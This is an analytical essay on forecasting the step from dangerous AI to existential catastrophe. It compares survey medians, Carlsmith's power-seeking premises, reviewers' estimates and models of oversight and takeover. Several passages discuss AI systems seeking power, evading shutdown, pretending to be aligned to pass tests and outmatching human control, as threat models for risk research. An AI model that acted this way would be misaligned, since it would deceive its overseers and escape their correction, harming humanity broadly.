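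Other answers suggest that the two groups disagree greatly about timing. The institute asked when, if ever, AI will have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't regard this as a bad outcome, so the dates are not forecasts of disaster. But they show that the sceptics expect centuries to pass between the arrival of powerful AI and this displacement, while many in the concerned group expect both well before 2100.

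Both groups may expect "powerful AI", but their forecasts of economic growth are another sign that they may not be imagining the same thing. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that world output will exceed its previous peak by at least 15% in some year by 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's.

The possibility that people build powerful AI but don't deploy it, perhaps because it costs too much or governments decide against it, explains very little of why the sceptics' implied step is so low. Their median for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Subtracting 20.4% from the 90% leaves about 70% for powerful AI that people deploy, which raises the sceptics' implied step only from 0.13% to 0.17%.

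What would matter is a low probability for dangerous superintelligence itself. The institute didn't ask for one, but it is easy to work out what different answers would imply for a sceptic whose forecast of existential catastrophe is 0.12%, if every catastrophe comes from dangerous superintelligence:

| Chance of dangerous superintelligence by 2100 | Implied step |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
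| 1% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 24% |

A sceptic who gave dangerous superintelligence a 0.5% chance this century would imply about the same step as the table gives for the concerned group. A forecast that low could result from two much less extreme ones. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow sceptics would find this high. If a sceptic accepted 15% as the chance of misalignment and gave superintelligence a 10% chance (an invented figure) of arriving by 2100, dangerous superintelligence would have a 1.5% chance. The implied step would then be 0.12 ÷ 1.5, or 8%.

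The concerned group's step would also rise. If they gave dangerous superintelligence a 50% chance, another invented figure, their 20% would imply a step of 40%, and the two groups would differ by a factor of five instead of 170. The study is therefore good evidence that the groups disagree about what follows powerful AI, but much weaker evidence that they disagree about what follows dangerous superintelligence.

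The study counts catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, which don't require a misaligned system, so correcting for them lowers the implied step. The sceptics' median was 0.03% for humans deliberately using powerful AI to cause extinction, 0.02% for AI causing it intentionally, and 0.01% for AI causing it by accident. The concerned group's medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%. If medians can be added at all, misuse makes up half of the sceptics' extinction risk and about 3% of the concerned group's. Removing it would roughly halve the sceptics' implied step and barely change the concerned group's.

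### A broader outcome narrows the gap

The study's definition of existential catastrophe is narrower than Ord's. If AI took over permanently and kept two million people alive in a rich economy, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under the institute's. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% partly because they now gave more weight to a takeover that people survive, which they put at 10%. Under Ord's definition, that change would not have been a reason to lower the forecast.

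The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused mainly by AI or by people using it: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a collapse in well-being that left the median country below 4 out of 10 on a scale of life satisfaction. (The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.) Dividing the medians for this set by the medians for powerful AI gives much more similar results.

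| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Implied steps from powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (institute's definition) | 0.12% | 20% | 0.13% and 23% |
| Any of the bad outcomes | 7.6% | 35% | 8% and 40% |

The factor between the implied steps drops from about 170 to less than five. A sceptic can therefore think that powerful AI is quite likely to do terrible harm but almost certainly won't wipe out humanity this century. The second row isn't a forecast of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, however. It includes the loss of half the population and decades of misery, which people could recover from, and it excludes a permanent AI takeover that left everyone comfortable.

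The two groups' forecasts are closer still over the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance that none of the bad outcomes would happen, which implies a total risk of 30%, and the median concerned participant gave 60%, which implies 40%. The groups differ on timing. The concerned group put the risk at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because medians can't be added safely.) Much of the sceptics' apparent optimism about the period before 2100 is an expectation that the danger will come later.

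The concerned group also thinks a very good future is more likely. It gave a median 38% chance that by 2100 people will have deployed powerful AI and life satisfaction in the typical country will be above 8 out of 10. The sceptics gave 13.5% and put more weight on a middling future. People who think AI will transform the world seem to expect an extreme result, whether good or bad, while the sceptics doubt that it will change so much so soon.

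### Asking for the conditional probability

Dividing one forecast by another gives a conditional probability indirectly, but the institute also asked for some directly. For each of 37 possible events, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute was looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 (with one exception) and would change people's minds about the longer term.

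The most useful question for this step was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down outside a controlled environment. This is still far from superintelligence, but it is nearer to "dangerous" than a high score across economic domains. The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 would be 1% if this happened and 0.1% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be 25% if it happened and about 23% if it didn't.

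The groups differ by a factor of 25 on this condition. That suggests some of the sceptics' low risk estimate comes from doubt that such systems will exist soon, because they gave the finding itself only a 1% chance, against 25% in the concerned group. Two sceptics would have gone as high as 5%. But even assuming the systems had these capabilities, the sceptics as a group thought catastrophe very unlikely.

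These answers don't isolate the effect of the capabilities, because most participants seem to have asked themselves what kind of world they would be in if the event had happened. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system clever enough to pass such a test would probably not reveal itself, so a successful demonstration would mostly mean that the system was aligned. A conditional probability can therefore be low because the condition is harmless, or because learning that it holds is good news about something else.

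The answers were not very stable either. The institute asked twice about a pair of escalating AI disasters, the larger of which would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion in damage. When participants had about ten minutes, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, which is lower than their forecast without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Because the disasters went from a bad sign to a good one when participants had more time, the 23% step should be read as a rough estimate.

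One sceptic found a similar inconsistency in their own forecasts. When they worked through a series of questions based on Carlsmith's stages, they got a probability about a hundred times lower than the one they had given directly.

The cruxes did little to explain the disagreement. For the median pair of opponents, the METR question would narrow the gap most, but the institute calculated that learning its answer would shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant lowering their forecast if METR did not find the capabilities. If METR did find them, the pair would end up further apart, because the concerned participant's forecast would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% while the sceptic's would barely move from 0.2%.

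### From catastrophe to extinction in the 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts in several fields worked together on forecasts of the main threats to humanity, with rewards for arguments that persuaded others. A *catastrophe* in the tournament is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and *extinction* includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues give the medians for AI, from which the last row follows:

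| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Implied share of catastrophes that end in extinction | 18% | 25% |

This share covers less than the full step from dangerous AI to existential catastrophe. It applies much later, once at least 800 million people are already dead or dying, and it leaves out every future in which humans lose control without mass deaths. The experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause deaths on that scale. The experts thought such a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' medians imply fairly similar chances that, if it happened, it would kill everyone.

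The adversarial collaboration allows a rough comparison, because its participants also forecast the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years before 2100. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. Dividing their forecasts of existential catastrophe by these medians gives shares of 12% and 63%. The groups therefore differ by a factor of 32 on the chance that most people die, and by a factor of five on the chance that humanity then fails to recover. Whether a few people could survive in remote places thus accounts for only part of the dispute.

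The sceptics' 12% is lower than the superforecasters' 18% in the tournament, even though a disaster that kills 60% of people is closer to extinction than one that kills 10%. This is probably because the institute picked its sceptics from tournament participants who thought extinction especially unlikely. Likewise, it picked concerned participants whose median of 20% was far above the tournament experts' 3% for extinction.

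Nuclear war is a useful comparison because it could kill hundreds of millions of people without anyone intending to kill everyone. Survivors would face hunger and cold, but they would not be hunted down by the weapons. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration left nuclear war off a list of technologies that could end humanity because it would probably leave survivors. A misaligned AI might have a reason to go after survivors if it saw them as a threat. A forecaster who believes this should expect a larger share of AI catastrophes than of nuclear ones to end in extinction, unlike a forecaster who sees AI as one more weapon. In the tournament, the experts gave higher extinction risks than the superforecasters for both nuclear weapons and AI. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the gap was much larger for AI, so general pessimism about technology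 does not fully explain the experts' greater concern.

### The forecasters' track record

Some of the tournament's short-term questions have resolved, and the forecasters did badly on AI. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, according to a September 2025 follow-up, both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred. The guide is a secondary source, but a question that Rosenberg and colleagues mention shows the same pattern. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

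These misses are about how fast AI improves, so they bear most directly on forecasts of arrival. If arrival means powerful AI, the sceptics in the collaboration have little left to correct, because they already gave it a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100%, while keeping their implied chance of catastrophe given powerful AI the same, would move their forecast of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

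Superintelligence is different, because the sceptics seem to expect it much later. The hypothetical sceptic who gave dangerous superintelligence a 1.5% chance by 2100, and catastrophe a 0.12% chance, put the step between them at 8%. If faster progress persuaded them to raise the 1.5% to 15%, their forecast of catastrophe would rise to 1.2%, but the step would still be 8%.

The track record could still affect the step indirectly. If AI improves faster than people expect, they may have less time to learn how to control it, which would make catastrophe more likely once it is dangerous. Someone who was badly wrong about AI's capabilities may also deserve less trust about its consequences, but that applies to both groups, since the experts underestimated progress too. Those errors also don't show whether to revise the step up or down, because a mathematics score doesn't measure whether a future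 system will have harmful goals or whether people will be able to stop it.

Short-term questions also do little to distinguish the two groups. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments and still disagreed about extinction, so a surprise in 2025 could prove both wrong without favouring either view of the step. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over several decades, and little evidence about whether conditional forecasts are accurate. Most of the collaboration's crux questions resolve by 2030 and will show which group understood the next few years of AI better. The institute leaves open how much weight that result should have in judging forecasts for the rest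 of the century.

A reader on the same forum makes a stronger case for deferring to the sceptics. The reader says that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that doesn't persuade careful people with good records is probably wrong too. The superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI weaken this case, because their good record came mostly from other subjects. It still has some force, because the concerned group's high probability for the step depends on reasoning that nobody has been able to test.

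## How to split the estimate into stages

Dividing one forecast by the other gives a single number for everything that happens between powerful AI and catastrophe. A low number doesn't show whether the forecaster expects AI to be easy to align, easy to contain or benign once in charge, so each stage needs its own estimate. The best-known attempt to do this is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A dozen reviewers and a panel of superforecasters have since estimated the same stages, so readers can see where they disagree.

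### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and so ruin its future. He breaks this scenario into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

He starts with a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable to build *APS* (advanced, planning, strategically aware) *systems*. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. It also understands the world well enough to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because an APS system could beat humans in a few areas and lose to them in others.

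If people can build APS systems, he gives an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He uses "incentive" loosely. If people want tables, and manufacturers only know how to make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants them to be flammable. Similarly, a company that only wants its engineering done might find that an APS system is the cheapest way to do it. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead.

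The third premise, which Carlsmith puts at 40%, is that building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive enough to deploy. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems for how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many of the systems that don't. He thinks a system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but that this is a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be looking for.

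He then gives a 65% chance that some deployed systems will seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller failures to come first and frighten people into acting. But he also thinks some developers will be less careful than others and is pessimistic about countries coordinating, so he doesn't go lower.

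Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to premise five, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. Humans can remain in charge after losses much bigger than $1 trillion. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban whole classes of AI system.

Finally, he gives a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. He says he hasn't thought about this premise very much. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the AI systems in control would create a valuable future.

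Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit every premise, such as scientists building an APS system out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to. He leaves out people misusing obedient AI and misaligned AI that causes damage without seeking power, so the 5% doesn't cover all the risk from AI. It is also very uncertain. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

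### Where "dangerous" begins

Each row of the next table shows the product of the probabilities up to that point, which is the chance that all the premises so far are true. Dividing the final 5.1% by that product gives the chance that the remaining premises are also true, given that the earlier ones are.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | Remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
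| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Failures cost over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | – |

The same person's beliefs therefore give a step of 10%, 25%, 38% or 95%, depending on where "dangerous AI" begins. The three readings of "dangerous" match these starting points fairly well. If it means capable enough to be a threat, the count starts after the first or second premise and the step is about 8–10%. If the systems must also be misaligned, the count starts around the third premise. If they must be in a position to act, it starts around the fourth.

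The match is loosest for misalignment, the reading that matters most here. Premise three can be true before anyone has built a misaligned system, since it only compares how hard aligned and misaligned systems are to build. By the time premise four is true, people have deployed misaligned systems that have done $1 trillion of damage. A misaligned APS system arrives between those two points, so Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% to 38% chance of existential catastrophe once one exists. The chance would presumably be higher for a misaligned superintelligence, because he says conditioning on sufficiently advanced systems would raise his numbers.

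*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) avoids this awkwardness by dividing the stages differently. In one stage, some capable systems develop goals that conflict with human goals. In the next, some of those systems seek power. The arrival of dangerous AI then falls exactly on a boundary between stages. Separating goals from power-seeking also allows for a system that has conflicting goals but never finds it worthwhile to seek power.

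### What shorter timelines change

Many people now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did in 2021. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published arrival dates, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. The Metaculus date was 2032 as of April 2026. All the dates fall well before 2070, and AI that capable would probably exceed the requirements for an APS system. Someone who trusts these dates should give premise one a probability close to 100%.

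With Carlsmith's other five numbers unchanged, that raises the total from 5% to only about 8%:

**0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08**

Carlsmith already thought APS systems were likely to be feasible, so becoming certain of it can multiply his total by no more than about 1.5. His probability of catastrophe given feasible APS systems stays at 8%. Someone who started with his original views, was alarmed by fast progress, and now says 30% must therefore have changed their mind about something else as well. A change in premise one alone could not have taken Carlsmith himself from 5% to more than 10% either.

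Changing the other numbers may be reasonable. Carlsmith gave premise three 40% on the assumption that researchers might have fifty years to work on alignment. If they have five, the problem is more likely to remain unsolved. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for failures to happen and spread. As an invented example, raising premise three to 60%, premise four to 75% and premise five to 50%, with premise one at 100%, gives a total of 17%. APS systems that arrive soon will also probably resemble today's, which makes experiments on today's systems better evidence about them. Those experiments could lead someone to raise or lower premise three, depending on how they interpret the results.

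### Where the reviewers disagree

The questionnaire for reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims. The table gives the answers of everyone who put a number on at least the first five premises, and the median answers of superforecasters whom the forecasting company Good Judgment asked the same questions. The last column shows the product of the probabilities with premise one set to 100%.

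| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Failures | 5. Disempowered | 6. Catastrophe | Overall | If feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Good Judgment | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
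| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 57% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 15% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 14% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
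| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 17% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.5% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if they came, while the anonymous reviewer thought they were almost certain but expected early warnings to prevent any large failure. If both became sure that APS systems were coming, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the anonymous reviewer's would barely change. Wallace also suspected that nobody could build such systems without understanding their motivations. If a company did, he would have a reason to raise his 30% for premise three, so even 17% may be too low.

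As a reviewer, Aschenbrenner gave APS systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. Growiec and Prettner now cite his 2024 work for an arrival date of 2027. If he had kept his other answers, this large change in timing would have raised his estimate of catastrophe from 0.5% to only 2%.

Kokotajlo gave an overall probability of 65%, well above the 44% he would get by multiplying his six answers. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their totals, and he was one of several who worried that using a chain of stages makes the total too low. Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two of Thorstad's answers, 0.1% for alignment being much harder and 0.5% for disempowerment.

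Nate Soares isn't in the table because he merged some of the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but calls that number much too low. His answers fit a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, which has only three premises:

| | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
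| Alignment is much harder | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 5% | 77% | 17 |

The biggest difference is over what happens once people have deployed misaligned systems, which Soares thinks would almost certainly lead to ruin. His shorter timelines explain little of the gap. He thinks very few systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage and still weak enough for people to stop, so he doesn't expect many useful warnings. He also expects governments and companies to respond badly to any that come. On that view, premises four and five describe almost the same event.

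The superforecasters disagree with Soares most sharply on this point. In Good Judgment's exercise, they forecast alone, then challenged each other as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. They rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three as less likely. Their medians for the first three multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%, a gap of about fifty times, with premise five alone accounting for a factor of eight.

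That helps show whether sceptics doubt that dangerous AI will arrive or doubt what it would do, which the Forecasting Research Institute's study left open. Good Judgment's superforecasters thought alignment was more likely than not to be much harder than building something dangerous that looks attractive, and they put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at around 10%, but they expected people to contain the damage. The institute's sceptics were a different group, though, and containing an APS system may be easier than containing a superintelligence.

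The factor of fifty is probably too large, because multiplying medians is unreliable. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when they estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%. Starting from 1% gives a probability of 2.4% for the remaining premises given the first three, about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. Values also account for part of the difference. Carlsmith gives little weight to the superforecasters' 40% for the last premise because he regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill.

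### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive, rather than the steps that lead to catastrophe. In a *technical plateau*, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

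Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To get the probability of that, they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when its turn comes, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. They work out several such profiles, and stopping their multiplication partway gives the step as well:

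| Profile | Powerful AI | Powerful AI that alignment fails to make safe | Humanity destroyed | Step from powerful AI | Step after alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |
| "Alignment fan" | 72% | 36% | 21.6% | 30% | 60% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 66.5% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 72% | 90% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 81% | 90% |

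The last column, the chance that oversight fails, is close to the step from dangerous superintelligence to existential catastrophe. The match isn't exact, because an obedient system that would kill on a terrorist's orders also counts as one that alignment has failed to make safe. The two "fans" have similar expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive, but the alignment fan's risk is less than half the other's because they put more trust in both alignment and oversight.

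The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times more likely than the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues write that this is how much more likely the optimist thinks survival is, but the optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a difference of a factor of about three.

Their time frame is a few thousand years, and oversight looks much less promising over that period than over fifty years. Every safeguard they consider depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, humanity would have about a 96% chance of reaching 2070 but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Better AI could also improve the safeguards, but they reply that safety would sometimes lag behind capability, and that over a long enough time those lapses would be enough to destroy humanity. Someone could accept all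 of this, put the long-run chance that oversight fails at 90%, and still agree with Carlsmith about the period to 2070.

The outcome is different too. "Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. It doesn't include rule by AI systems that leave people free in their private lives, though under Ord's definition such rule could well be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

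Survival stories suit someone who finds every account of catastrophe far-fetched, because that person has to say what they expect to prevent one and how confident they are that it will work. If plateaus have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the total risk under 5% requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will succeed. The stories also help people decide what to do. Those relying on a ban might want to use accidents to build support for one, while those relying on oversight should fund better ways to detect misaligned systems.

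Soares objects to the assumption that any one success is enough. He thinks many things must all go right for humanity to survive. If three safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of working, humanity survives 87.5% of the time when it needs only one of them and 12.5% of the time when it needs all three. His view would fit better than the one he criticizes if oversight failed to catch a deceptive system because researchers never understood its goals.

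### Putting takeover before misalignment

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, use a tree with four probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the world's main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, it is misaligned with probability p₃. If it starts out aligned, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not *corrigible*, which means that it won't correct its goals when circumstances change or people learn that the original goals were wrong. Two branches end in ruin:

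**p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄**

When all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. In another of Growiec and Prettner's examples, arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment each have a 30% chance, and non-corrigibility has a 50% chance, which gives a total of about 20%. The totals are almost equal, but the probability of ruin given transformative AI is 37.5% in the first example and 19.5% in the second. They name the first example after Yoshua Bengio and the second after Dario Amodei, but they chose the four probabilities themselves to fit each man's published total, and warn against attributing them to him.

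Their definition of "takeover" includes both AI seizing control against human wishes and people handing decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. The tree therefore suits a gradual loss of control, and trouble that appears long after the handover. It also suits their purpose of weighing risk against growth, since each branch has its own economic outcome, and in their model growth explodes only if AI takes over.

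The tree is less useful for finding the step from dangerous superintelligence to existential catastrophe. Misalignment appears in it only after a takeover, so it leaves out misaligned systems that people contain, and the chance of dangerous superintelligence can't be calculated from it. Every takeover by a misaligned system is also assumed to end in ruin, so a forecaster who thinks such a system might leave humanity a decent future can't include that possibility.

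### Origin, scaling and endgame

Questions about alignment make no sense for other threats, so comparing AI with them requires a more general split. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides any such disaster into how it starts, how it grows into a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone. *Defense in depth*, an online reference article that draws on this work, calls these phases origin, scaling and endgame. A virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory, spread around the world, and finally reach the most isolated villages. Prevention defends against the first phase, response against the second, and resilience against the third.

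In Carlsmith's argument, the origin stage covers most of the first four premises and the scaling stage covers the fifth. No premise corresponds to the endgame stage, because he counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe whether or not people survive it. The 2022 tournament's 18–25%, the implied share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction, is an endgame estimate. The split therefore suits forecasts of extinction but is a poor fit for forecasts of existential catastrophe, since a takeover that leaves people alive never reaches the endgame. It also comes from work on disasters in general, most of which don't involve an opponent that plans ahead. A hostile AI might prepare for the response before it did anything noticeable. If it did, getting past one defence would make it more likely to get past the next.

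*Defense in depth* points out that when the probabilities of the phases are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total, whatever that probability was. The probability of going from misaligned AI to catastrophe changes only if the halved phase is part of that step. Halving Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment halves both that probability and his total, while halving his 65% for feasibility halves only his total.

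### Choosing the stages

Each stage needs a definition, such as Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, that is clear enough for people to agree later whether the stage happened. "Strategic awareness" is too vague. An AI expert among Good Judgment's superforecasters gave two forecasts for two readings of the term, and Carlsmith had to average them. Loose definitions may also explain why the superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then.

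The stages should also be ordered so that each is necessary for the next. If catastrophe can happen without one of them, multiplying their probabilities misses some of the risk, which is why Carlsmith calls his own estimate a lower bound. When catastrophe can follow whether or not an event happens, the forecaster needs a branch for each case. Nanda wanted a separate stage for warning shots, the recoverable accidents that might prompt people to act, but disaster can follow with or without them. If warnings have a 60% chance of coming, and large failures have a 50% chance after warnings and an 87.5% chance without them (all invented numbers), the chance of large failures is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875, or 65%. That matches Carlsmith's figure for premise four.

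Each stage's probability should be estimated as if all the earlier stages have happened. For premise five, this means imagining a world where companies have deployed power-seeking systems, any earlier warnings were not enough, and the damage has passed $1 trillion. Someone who pictures today's world with one rogue program is answering an easier question. Critics of long chains say that people seldom manage to imagine all the earlier stages as having happened, so the product of the probabilities comes out too low.

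Lastly, one of the boundaries should fall on the event from which the forecaster wants to measure the step. For dangerous superintelligence, two stages after it are enough. With T for an AI takeover:

**P(E given D) ≈ P(T given D) × P(E given T and D)**

This is approximate because it leaves out catastrophes in which a dangerous superintelligence exists but never takes over, such as a war between governments over who controls it. Using Carlsmith's numbers and starting after premise three, the first factor is 0.65 × 0.4, or 26%, and the second is 95%. Among the others in the reviewers' table, the first factor ranges from 0.15% (Thorstad) to 86% (Kokotajlo), and the second only from 40% to 98%.

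## Estimating the step from dangerous AI to an AI takeover

Carlsmith's 26% chance of takeover is for APS systems. The chance should be higher for a misaligned superintelligence, which would beat people at nearly every important task, not just a few.

How much higher depends on whether it would try to gain lasting control and whether it would succeed:

**P(T given D) = P(it tries, given D) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)**

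An AI could try to take over by persuading people to hand over power as well as by seizing it. If a misaligned superintelligence had an 80% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tried (both numbers are invented), the chance of a takeover would be 40%. The two probabilities tend to rise together, because a system that could take over easily would have more reason to try.

### The case for a short step

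The best-known case for a short step is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay from the same year, reaches the same conclusion. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. If they expect extinction to come from a misaligned superintelligence taking over, they must also put the chance of takeover, given such a system, above 90%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed 90% unless every factor does.

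MIRI starts its argument from the size of the capability gap. It compares superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats every human player, and expects people to be just as outmatched in the wider world once AI can operate there. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of the book, accepts this part of the case. But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and it would lose if it had only a king and a few pawns. Humanity would start with nearly all the resources, including the armies, the factories and the legal authority to switch machines off.

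MIRI argues that a superintelligence that started with few resources would soon gain more. As a lower bound, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week, and MIRI expects them to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating systems might also gain power through numbers alone. If the systems could redesign themselves, each improvement might speed up the next. MIRI cites the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to advance from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. That shows how quickly AI can pass human level in a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice, but it is weaker evidence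 about war or politics, where a system can't play millions of practice rounds.

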